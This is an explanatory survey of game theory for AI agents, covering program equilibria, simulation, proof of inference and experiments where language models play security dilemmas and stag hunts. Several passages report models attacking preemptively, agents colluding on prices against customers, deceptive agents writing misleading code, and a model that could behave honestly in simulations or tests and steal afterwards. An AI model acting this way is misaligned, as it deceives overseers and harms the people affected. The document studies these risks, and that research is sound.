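The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing its own. In Tennenholtz's example, a program attacks unless the other's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program do not attack each other, even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and neither player gains by switching to a program that attacks, because the changed code would provoke an attack.

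A single extra space in the code would also provoke an attack. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) therefore studies programs that look for proofs about what the other program will do. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches every proof up to a certain length and attacks unless it finds a proof that the other program will hold back. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never holds back against an attacker.

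When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, neither program attacks if the search allows long enough proofs. This result is hard to predict because each program seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on without end. When asked, about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty guessed that the search would fail and both programs would attack.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains this. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs restrain themselves". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find that proof and restrain themselves, which would make the statement true. This conditional can be proved from the programs' code, so a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that the statement does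 have a short enough proof. Both programs therefore find it and restrain themselves.

The same reasoning can also lead to conflict. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") attacks only if it finds a proof that the other program will attack. By Löb's theorem, the expectation of attack is self-fulfilling, so two CUPODs attack each other. Programs that stay at peace only because they fail to predict an attack can end up fighting when they become easier to read.

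Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. DUPOC attacks because it finds no proof that CUPOD will be harmless, while CUPOD restrains itself only because it finds no proof that DUPOC will attack. An agent therefore has to be trustworthy in a way that others can verify. As Critch and colleagues put it, DUPOC doesn't reward programs made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse efficiently.

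#### How much an agent has to reveal

Full transparency is a strong assumption, so Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much programs could learn about each other. In their model, eight simple programs played a prisoner's dilemma. Each program estimated which program it faced and held back from attacking only if it was confident enough that the other was one it would cooperate with. In one case, programs required 80% confidence and received signals that reflected how programs behave. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the other's identity, every equilibrium was mutual attack. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

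Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even under full transparency, because a program that always attacks will do so whatever it reads. But in the simulations with full transparency, populations in which successful programs became more common never ended in mutual attack.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result about stealth. Suppose each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. Then the equilibria in which players don't randomise their choice of program have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game, where nobody reads any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual attack. In the assurance game, both peace and mutual attack remain possible, so reading the code doesn't help security seekers choose between them.

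#### Readable is not the same as understood

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Even if the model's owner published all of them, another agent might still be unable to prove what the model would do. Duclaux and colleagues regard this gap between toy programs and large neural networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory. They expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs.

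*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a different route and uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. They judge what the code means instead of proving what it will do. This is more practical, but it loses DUPOC's guarantee. The reader may be mistaken, and an exploiter could write code that misleads it. (How much language models cooperate when they can read each other's code is a question for experiments.)

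An owner can avoid part of the problem by putting a short, readable program in charge of the dangerous permissions. The language model could ask to revoke another agent's access, but the program would refuse unless that agent had attacked first. Other agents would then need to understand only the program. This works if the model has no other way to attack and nobody can trick the program into recording an attack that never happened.

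### Running a copy of the other agent

An agent that can't understand another's code may still be able to run it and see what it does. But if two programs each simulate the other, the simulation never ends, because each simulated program starts a simulation of its own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by restraining itself with a small probability *ε*, without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, one program in the chain eventually restrains itself without starting another simulation, and all the programs before it copy that move.

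With *ε* at 10%, the chain ends after ten steps on average. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used for repeated games (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), a program that always attacks averages 1.4, because it gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise. A program that shows restraint gets 3. The method needs no understanding of the other program, but it does not extend easily to larger groups. With three agents, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

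*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) considers a case in which only one party can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an investor, Alice, and a robot that acts for Bob. If Alice lends the robot $100,000 and it is honest, she and Bob each make $20,000. If it steals the money, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Without more information, Alice should refuse to lend, and both get nothing.

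Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and find out exactly what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because Bob would then always send an honest robot and she would do better to save the fee. In one equilibrium, Bob sends a thief 2% of the time, and Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and lends without checking the other 20%. She makes $17,600 on average and Bob makes $20,000, so both gain a lot from the possibility of simulation even though it doesn't eliminate theft.

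This arrangement fails if the robot uses random numbers that Alice can't predict. She can then learn only how often the robot steals by simulating it. Bob can make it honest just over 83% of the time, which leaves Alice barely willing to lend once she has paid for the simulation. But her expected profit no longer covers the fee, so she has no reason to simulate, and she walks away again. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so to predict what one will do, Alice would need its source of randomness as well as the model itself.

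Kovařík and colleagues find that Alice can restore cooperation if she has the option of partly trusting the robot. For example, she might be able to lend through a safer channel, where an honest robot earns each side $10,000 and a thief takes only $25,000, and the robot can't tell which channel she is using. If the robot is honest less than about 88% of the time, simulating it leads her to choose the safer channel, and Bob earns less. Bob therefore has a reason to keep the robot honest about 88% of the time, and Alice makes a profit if the simulation costs little enough. An agent could do something similar by sharing only some of its files.

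All of this assumes that the copy behaves like the original. A model that recognises a simulation, as some models recognise tests, could be honest there and steal afterwards.

### Proving which model is running

Reading and simulating code are useless if an agent shows one program and runs another. Cryptography offers a way to rule this out, often called proof of inference ("inference" here means running a trained model). It works in three steps:

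1. The owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but the owner cannot later match it to different ones.
2. When the agent produces an output, it also produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint computed the output from a particular input.
3. The other agent checks the proof, which takes much less work than running the model and does not require access to the weights.

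The proof has to cover the first agent's instructions as part of the input, since the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Producing such proofs for large models has so far taken much more computation than running the models. An alternative that needs less computation is a chip that signs a statement about the software loaded on it, but other agents have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the owner hasn't tampered with the chip.

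A proof of this kind lets an agent use what others have learned about its counterpart's model. If an independent laboratory has tested the model with that fingerprint, the results apply to the counterpart itself and not just to a model its owner claims to be using. Two agents can also carry out Tennenholtz's identity check without publishing their code, by comparing fingerprints of their programs and instructions. A match would also support the reasoning described earlier, in which an agent expects its copy to make the same choice.

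But the proof only identifies a model. It cannot show that the model is peaceful, or that the owner isn't running a second, hostile agent somewhere else.

### The price of openness

An agent that lets others inspect its system also reveals its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this problem has prevented most arms control between states. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is keeping an agreement, but what they see may help an enemy attack that state. For many weapons, any inspection thorough enough to verify the agreement would reveal too much for the state to be secure. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War.

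The lockout example shows how inspection could start a fight. An agent whose backups are safe has S = 0 and can tolerate a risk of attack of up to 1/2. If it puts the risk at 20%, it holds back. Suppose its partner then inspects the system and learns where the backups are. An attack could now destroy them, so S falls to −6 and the threshold to 1/8. The inspected agent should now attack, even though its partner found nothing wrong and it still puts the risk at 20%.

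Agents can reduce this danger by revealing less. An inspector that both sides trust can look at everything and report only whether an agent has kept the agreement. A cryptographic proof can sometimes prove one fact about an agent, such as that it has no permission to delete its neighbour's files, without revealing anything else. Kovařík and colleagues also find cases where some privacy makes cooperation possible. If the simulated party needs to keep its exact move private, both sides can do better when simulation reveals only the probabilities of its moves.

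In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a different solution, in which an agent commits to reveal private information only if the other agent's program meets certain conditions, such as revealing its own information in return and not using what it learns to attack. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, such programs can reach outcomes as good as those possible without secrets. The agents must be able to verify the information they receive, since otherwise they could lie to each other. The commitment must also cover everything the recipient can do with the information, and a recipient that can secretly pass it to an accomplice can evade the commitment.

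#### Threats and commitment races

A program that others can read makes threats as credible as promises. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates the general result that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These outcomes include peace on equal terms, but also an arrangement in which one agent takes nearly all the gains and its program attacks any partner that refuses. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of improving agents' ability to commit, and suggest research on limiting that ability.

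If the first agent to make a threat gets its way, each has a reason to commit before the other does, which creates a commitment race. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource. If neither commits to a threat, each gets 3. If only one commits, it gets 4 and the other gives way and gets 2. If both commit, they fight and each gets 0. Committing is the better choice as long as the chance that the other commits is below 1/3. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each commits a third of the time, so one meeting in nine ends in a fight that neither wanted.

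This is a game of chicken, so an agent that expects the other to commit should hold back. But it may have to decide before it can read the other's code. Reading each other's code lets security seekers exchange assurances, but a bargainer gains by not reading it, because a threat can't influence an agent that never learns of it.

Agents can make the race less intense by committing only to conditional restraint, as DUPOC does, and leaving the division of gains open to negotiation. An owner could also bar its agent from making any threat that a human can't cancel. That agent might lose some bargains to less careful rivals, so the restriction is easier to maintain if a platform imposes it on everyone.

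### Names and reputations

An agent that can't prove what it will do can point to its record under a permanent identifier. But an identifier deters attacks only if a new name is hard to get. If an attacker can return at once under a new name and receive the same trust as before, it keeps the 2 it gained under the repeated-game payoffs above and loses nothing, however reliably its victims detect attacks.

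The other agents can respond by distrusting every newcomer for a while. Suppose they refuse to cooperate during a probation period, so that a newcomer gets 1 per round instead of 3, and that each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. Two rounds of probation are then enough to make attacking unprofitable if victims detect every attack, but five are needed if they detect only 30% of attacks. Honest newcomers have to go through the same probation as exploiters with new names. With a five-round probation, an honest agent that exists for only ten rounds would be distrusted for half of them.

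A deposit can replace probation. An agent hands over something of value when it registers and loses the deposit if the operator concludes that the agent has attacked. With a 30% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, an attack raises the chance of losing the deposit by 25 percentage points, so the deposit has to be worth at least 8 to offset a gain of 2 from attacking. An honest agent would then lose an average of 0.4 per round to false alarms. Deposits also favour rich owners over poor ones, who may be just as honest.

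Permanent names have weaknesses too. An owner could build a good reputation and sell it, or replace the model behind a trusted name. A rival could damage an honest agent's record with false accusations, or stage an attack that seems to come from it. Proof of inference would reveal that the model had been changed, but it would not reveal that an outsider had given the original model instructions unless it also covered everything the agent had read.

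It may be better to attach reputation to an agent's owner, because starting again under a new name is harder for an owner than for an agent. The owner then has a reason to test its agents, protect them from hijacking and compensate anyone they harm. But if thousands of agents share one owner's name, a single hijacked agent can make others suspect all of them, and agents with a low threshold for attacking may attack them before the owner can explain.

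## When language models attack in simple games, and what restrains them

The theory in the previous sections assumes that agents know their payoffs and reason correctly from them. Language models may do neither, so researchers have begun to have them play simple games and count how often they attack.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to the security dilemma. In each round, two agents running on the same model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them numbers. From best to worst for an agent, they are attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Each agent can reread its own earlier moves and reasons but not the other agent's.

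In the baseline version, the agents don't know how many rounds there will be. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send public messages. Every game stopped after ten rounds at most, so telling the agents the number of rounds changed only what they knew. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the share that ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls a war. He reports the totals and the changes from the baseline, and the other entries follow from them.

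| | Baseline | Three agents | Known last round | Public messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules. With the same baseline prompt, Anthropic's Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 games and OpenAI's GPT-5 in only one.

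Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in round one, before either agent had done anything, so they did not grow out of a spiral of hostile moves. Of the 29 games that got past round one, 28 stayed peaceful to the end.

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81.3%. If each model's agents had attacked independently at their baseline rate, the share would have risen only to about 71%, so the agents themselves had become more willing to attack. All three attacked at once in 33 of the 65 three-agent wars.

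Telling the agents that round ten was the last led to war in every game, and in 60 of 80 games the war began in round one. The agents often justified this by backward induction. They reasoned that both sides would attack in round ten because there was no future to protect, which left nothing to protect in round nine either, and so on back to round one.

That argument is correct for the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after an attack, but Chupilkin's ranking alone does not support it. Suppose payoffs add up over the rounds, with T = 3.5, R = 3 and P = 1. An agent that attacks a restrained partner in round nine gets 3.5 and the game ends. If it waits, it gets 3 in that round and 1 in the last, for a total of 4. Peace could then last nine rounds. The models had no numerical payoffs to check this with, and may have applied the textbook argument because the game resembled the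 textbook one.

### Fear or temptation

Chupilkin calls his game a security dilemma, but its payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking a peaceful agent (T) above mutual peace (R). An agent may therefore attack out of fear or temptation. In the three-agent version, GPT-5 gave both reasons at once. It wrote that "attacking gives my best outcome" if the others did nothing, and that attacking would avoid its worst outcome if one of them attacked.

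The models may not all have been playing a prisoner's dilemma, because the baseline prompt leaves open whether payoffs add up from round to round. Suppose they do, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and that after every peaceful round there is an even chance of another. Lasting peace is then worth 6 and a successful attack 5, so restraint is the best reply to restraint and the agents are in an assurance game. Sonnet reasoned this way and described an attack as giving up a stream of good outcomes for a single better one. GPT-5 tended to treat the first round as a separate choice. Some models may therefore have been more peaceful than others partly because they read the rules differently.

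Chupilkin also sorted the agents' written reasons by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 27.9% of entries were precautionary or preemptive, and 50.8% were about cooperating because the end of the game was unknown. With a third agent, the precautionary or preemptive share rose to 34.4%.

The 27.9% figure is the share of all entries, across every round, that were precautionary, not the share of attacks caused by fear. A game that ends in round one produces two entries and a peaceful game produces 20, so most of the 666 baseline entries come from agents that were at peace, including 400 from Sonnet, which never attacked. About 186 entries were precautionary but there were only 79 attacks, so at least 107 of the precautionary entries came from agents that did not then attack. Coding only the entries of agents that attacked would be more informative. Even then, the explanation may partly justify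 a choice the model had already made, because the prompt asks for the action first and the reasoning last.

### Why messages reduced war

Public messages cut the number of wars from 52 to 34. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, and the messages contain many examples of both. One GPT-5 agent proposed that neither side should attack without announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" a round earlier, which would have ruled out surprise attacks. Sonnet wrote of partnership and trust, and Gemini of shared long-term gains. But in 48.6% of its messages, GPT-5 openly argued for attacking first or called it the dominant move.

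But the agents could not have read any of these messages before acting in round one, when 33 of the 34 wars in this version began. Chupilkin writes that messages go into a public log that both agents see "in subsequent periods", so the log was still empty in round one. His example fits this, since a GPT-5 Mini agent cites its partner's first message as a reason for restraint in round two. The drop in round-one wars from 51 to 33 accounts for the whole difference between the two versions.

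After round one, messages could hardly make the games more peaceful, because 28 of the 29 surviving games without messages stayed peaceful. With messages, 46 of 47 did. Messages may have helped some agents keep the peace, but agents without them kept it just as well.

Something about having a channel must therefore have changed the first move. An agent that expects to talk later has more reason to keep the game going, and one that has to write a public statement may choose an action it would be comfortable announcing. (The baseline agents also filled in a message field, but nobody else saw it.) Alternatively, the instructions about messages may have made the situation sound more cooperative. Chupilkin's annex prints only the baseline prompt, so readers can't check that wording. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, though almost all of the drop came from two models. Gemini had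 eight fewer wars, GPT-5 Mini had nine fewer and GPT-5 had one fewer.

Two more versions of the game would help decide between these explanations. In one, the agents would expect a channel but never receive a message. In the other, they would read each other's messages before the first move. If war fell as much in the first version as it did in Chupilkin's experiment, the content of the messages would be irrelevant.

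### How to isolate fear

A cleaner test of the security dilemma would use numerical payoffs that make mutual restraint each agent's best outcome. It would last a single round, so that how much agents value future payoffs wouldn't matter. The agent would face a programmed opponent and know the probability *q* that this opponent attacks. At *q* = 0, a security seeker has no reason to attack, so any attack would reveal confusion or a wish to beat the other player. The experimenter would then raise *q* until the agent begins to attack. That value of *q* is the agent's actual tolerance threshold, which may differ from the one its payoffs imply.

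*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts that would suit this purpose. The standard one has R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of 1/3. The riskier one has R = 5, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, which gives a threshold of 1/4. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the riskier game leaves the choice unchanged and makes the game identical to the standard one, except that S is −1 instead of 0. An agent that faces a 30% risk of attack should therefore hold back in the standard game and attack in the riskier one. Since only S differs, only the fear of being caught defenceless could explain such a switch.

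Two models would then play each other, each stating before it moves how likely it thinks an attack is. This would separate agents that overestimate the risk of attack from agents that tolerate too little risk. Repeating the whole procedure with R and T swapped would measure temptation, since any attack at *q* = 0 would then be an attempt to gain.

### Games without temptation

Several recent experiments use assurance games, which capture part of the security dilemma. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four different models play a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10. A player that hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and anyone still hunting the stag then gets 0. Hunting a hare is milder than an attack, because it ruins the others' hunt but takes nothing from them. A player also can't gain by exploiting the others,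 because the reward for a hare is the same even when they all hunt the stag.

Before choosing, every player broadcasts one word. In an earlier experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, these one-word messages raised cooperation in the same game from 0% to 96.7%. Promises are more believable here than in Aumann's example, because a player that plans to hunt a hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the others do, and so has no reason to lure them into the stag hunt.

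El Mir and colleagues then hid some of the words. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one central player saw every word and the others saw only the central player's word. Only some groups knew about these limits. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag.

| | All words visible | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players know what they can see | 70% | 5% | 0% |
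| Players don't know | 100% | 100% | 80% |

No player in these games was hostile, and those in the ring had the same amount of information in both rows. Knowing that some words were hidden was enough to end cooperation. This resembles the effect of stealth, although no player was using stealth.

The payoffs alone do not justify so much caution. A player should hunt the stag as long as it puts the chance that anyone defects below 70%. In the ring, it has heard from two of the three others, so it would have to be extremely suspicious of the third to justify defecting. Its caution makes more sense if it expects the others to defect out of fear, since each of them also can't hear from one player. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear, which is self-fulfilling in this game.

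The wording of the prompts may also explain part of the collapse. Players who knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and were then asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The appendix seems to place this extra text in all three versions of the prompt, including the one in which every word was visible. If so, the extra text can't explain the whole collapse, because groups that saw everything still succeeded in 70% of rounds. But it probably did some harm, because groups that saw the same words without it succeeded every time. The other prompts also left out the number of players, so a player in the silent ring may not have known that anyone was missing.

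Trust also varied by model. In the ring whose limits the players knew, Llama hunted the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek did so only 8% of the time and Mixtral 7%. Because the hunt needs all four, DeepSeek and Mixtral were enough to make it fail for everyone.

A programmed player always promised "stag" but then hunted a hare, so the stag hunt could never succeed. The other players' willingness to hunt the stag fell from 98% in round one to 43% in round two. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting the stag permanently and averaged a payoff of 2.42 per round, while Qwen and Llama kept trying for it and averaged 0.45. In one set of these games, GPT-4o hunted a hare in round one in 8 of 13 trials, before it had seen anyone break a promise. It once explained that the others had all written "stag" but capitalized it differently, which might be a sign of uncertainty.

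#### When a few defections don't matter

Fear had much less effect in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, most of them newer than El Mir's, in groups of up to five copies. In the main setting, five players choose in turn whether to hunt stag or hare, and each sees the earlier choices. The stag hunt needs only three of them to succeed. Stag hunters get 4 each if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while a hare hunter gets 2 either way.

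A program secretly reversed some players' moves, both in the public record and in the game itself. The share of hunts that succeeded fell from 97% with one player reversed to 12% with four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals, not from a loss of trust. If all five players choose the stag and the program reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left.

To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues also recorded what the players had chosen before the program interfered. When the program reversed four players' moves, the original choices would still have produced enough stag hunters 78% of the time. Players whose moves were left alone became more cautious as they saw more hares, but only gradually. Counting failed hunts would have greatly overestimated how afraid the models were. The estimates are rough, because groups of five never played without reversed moves.

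Players have less to fear when a hunt can survive two defections than when a single defection ruins it. In Liu's game, a player who thinks that each of the four others is equally likely to choose the stag should join in if that probability is above about 39%. In El Mir's game, each of the three others has to be at least 67% likely to choose it. This supports the earlier argument for limiting what a single attacker can do, although the experiments also used different models, and nobody told Liu's players that there was anything to suspect.

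Language models can fail to cooperate even in an ordinary stag hunt, where no player can gain by exploiting another. When Tewolde and colleagues ran one as a check on their main experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to hunt the stag.

### Copies that defect together

Anthropic devotes one sentence to its experiment in which identical agents all defected at the same moment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It says their total rewards suffered badly but doesn't give the payoffs, the number of rounds or the number of agents, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

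Anthropic presents it as one case of a wider tendency. Agents with the same model and similar information often make the same choice, even when they have many options. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny. In the pricing game, the agents' similarity helped them cooperate at their customers' expense.

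Chupilkin's games show that copies of a model don't always act alike. Both agents ran on the same model with almost the same prompt, yet only one attacked in 25 of the 52 baseline wars. Both attacked in the other 27, which is about the number expected if they had chosen independently. Anthropic's agents could talk and had a shared history by the time they defected, which may have synchronised them.

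Kundu and colleagues found the opposite effect in most of their models, which cooperated once they were told that their opponent was similar enough. The models' reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs, and it increasingly included the argument that a similar opponent would make the same choice they did. At high similarity, this argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't mention telling its agents that they were copies. If it didn't, that may explain part of the difference.

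Kundu and colleagues also let models judge for themselves how similar they were by reading each other's answers and reasoning. The models nearly always concluded that they were very similar, so they cooperated more consistently than when fixed formulas calculated the similarity scores. An exploiter could easily have earned the same trust by copying its partner's writing style, without intending to make the same choice.

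### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game between an investor and a business, a three-player game of contributing to a common pool, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other. In all four games, the obstacle to cooperation is temptation, so these tests are better evidence about restraining exploiters than about reassuring security seekers.

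In the version with repetition, the same players met each round, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the versions with reputation, players changed partners every round but could see the new partner's recent record. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted, and the winning design applied to everyone who accepted it.

The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0%, where everyone defects, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoff after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

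| | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

A simple example shows why contracts do so well. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. If the players agree that anyone who attacks pays the other 1.5, attacking a restrained partner yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from mutual restraint. A restrained player who is attacked gets 1.5, more than the 1 from fighting back. Restraint is then the better move whatever the other player does, so the contract removes both the temptation and the fear. Any payment above 1 would work.

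A mediator might similarly promise to hold back for both players if both delegate to it, and to attack on behalf of the delegating player if only one does. A player can then delegate without risking being caught defenceless.

The models were fairly good at designing mediators and contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever anyone else did, as did 94% in the common-pool game. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough. The weaker models had more trouble using what others had designed. With mediators, GPT-4o often failed to delegate and reached only 24% of the cooperative payoff.

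Reputation did worst of the four mechanisms, which is a concern for open networks, where agents keep meeting strangers. In theory, all four can sustain full cooperation, though the version of reputation that shows only the partner's own record has a weaker guarantee. In practice, the models punished bad records but did not reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Showing them more history made things worse. A shared rule for judging records, for example that punishing a defector should not count against the punisher, might help, but Tewolde and colleagues did not give the players one.

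The selection results are encouraging because they suggest that the mechanisms keep working when models compete. With a mechanism in place, the models that cooperate do better and crowd out the rest, while without one the most cooperative models lose out. But the simulation only reweighted payoffs that the six models had already earned, so no model learned anything from it. A model trained to find loopholes might do better than any of the six.

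These results also depend on perfect enforcement. Contracts always pay out, mediators never cheat and nobody can hide a move. If the players detected only half of all attacks, the payment in the example would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to keep restraint the better choice. If they detected none, the contract would not deter attacks at all.

Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk because non-binding promises don't change the payoffs, so defection would remain the better move in a single prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin's result suggests that this argument isn't enough on its own. His models became more peaceful when they had a channel for such promises, even before they could read any.

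### Programs and plans that others can read

Work on program equilibrium shows that agents can cooperate without an enforcer if they can read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read such code. The researchers collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to read a program and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

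OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 88% correctly after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. It still got 84.2% right when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name. The models did worse on programs that use random numbers.

This is impressive but leaves little room for error. If 12% of the programs that a reader judged safe were hostile, an agent with a tolerance threshold of 1/8 (12.5%) would only just be right to trust its own judgement. The overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the mistakes were hostile programs judged safe. The test also used an opponent that always cooperates, so a program that turns hostile only against a particular opponent could pass it.

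In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other during play. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

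The deceivers wrote misleading code but gained little from it. They and the plain maximisers exploited the cooperative agents to some degree, but the cooperative agents limited the damage by writing defences against what they had read. Over time, the programs inspected each other less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and relied mostly on the opponent's past moves, much like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

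The game affected which kind of agent won in the long run. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection in the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on where it started. In their second game, two players collect coins on a grid, and each loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The plain maximisers always took over in that game. Readable code therefore gave cooperative agents a chance of surviving but did not guarantee it.

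#### Plans in plain language

An agent could also publish its strategy in ordinary words. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine short strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 apply each of them to every other. In each round, one player can read the other's strategy before deciding whether to share a sum equally or take it all. The recipient can't respond, so an attack carries no immediate danger. A player's only reason to share is that others may read its strategy before deciding whether to share with it.

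The best strategy shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last because eight of the nine strategies refused to share with it. With the payoffs Glass chose, a player gained about five times as much from being shared with once as it lost by sharing once, so sharing was worth the risk with anyone who might share back.

Two of the best strategies nonetheless took from each other. One refused to share with any strategy that was generous to exploiters. The other protected unconditionally generous strategies and refused to share with any strategy that would take from them. Both were meant to encourage cooperation, and each could read the other's rule perfectly. They conflicted because their rules about whom to punish were incompatible, which more transparency would not have solved.

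Glass's experiment also leaves out lying, because Claude applies each player's published text as written. Real agents could publish a peaceful plan and then follow another, unless they had a way to prove which plan they were using.

### How much toy games can show

A prompt with two moves and four payoffs is very different from the work of a deployed agent. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that such experiments cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She first objects that the games are too simple to generalise from, while more complex games make it hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well.

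Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the structure of the game. El Mir's groups did worse when their prompt contained extra text, even though they saw the same messages. The models' training data probably also includes the classic games. For example, Chupilkin's models used a textbook argument that did not clearly fit their game. Tewolde and colleagues reduced these problems by leaving out the games' names and giving the moves neutral labels, and the newer models still defected almost every time when no mechanism was in place.

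The foundation's third objection is that language models are not yet very strategic, so a model may cooperate only because it fails to see how to gain from defecting. This was a fair description of GPT-4o, which sometimes recognised the better move and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It fits newer models less well, because they consistently defect when they gain from it and cooperate when a good contract makes cooperation the better move.

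Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a stag hunt is easy to recognise. Better wording can't fully solve this, because hunting stags isn't a task that companies deploy agents to do.

The foundation proposes to measure the properties of agents instead of staging whole conflicts. It groups these properties into five clusters, which cover an agent's basic motives, how it models itself and others, how it communicates and makes commitments, how it treats norms, and how well it reasons strategically. Researchers would have to find out how each property affects interactions between agents and how strongly a given agent has it. They could measure a single property in many tasks, some of which wouldn't look like tests.

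For the security dilemma, the most useful properties on the list would be what an agent assumes about strangers, how well it judges whether they are trustworthy, and how easily strangers can exploit it. If researchers measured how likely an agent thinks a stranger is to attack, and how much risk it accepts before it stops cooperating, they should be able to predict which pairs of agents will fight. They could then test the prediction in a game, and the foundation accepts that simulations are useful for this.

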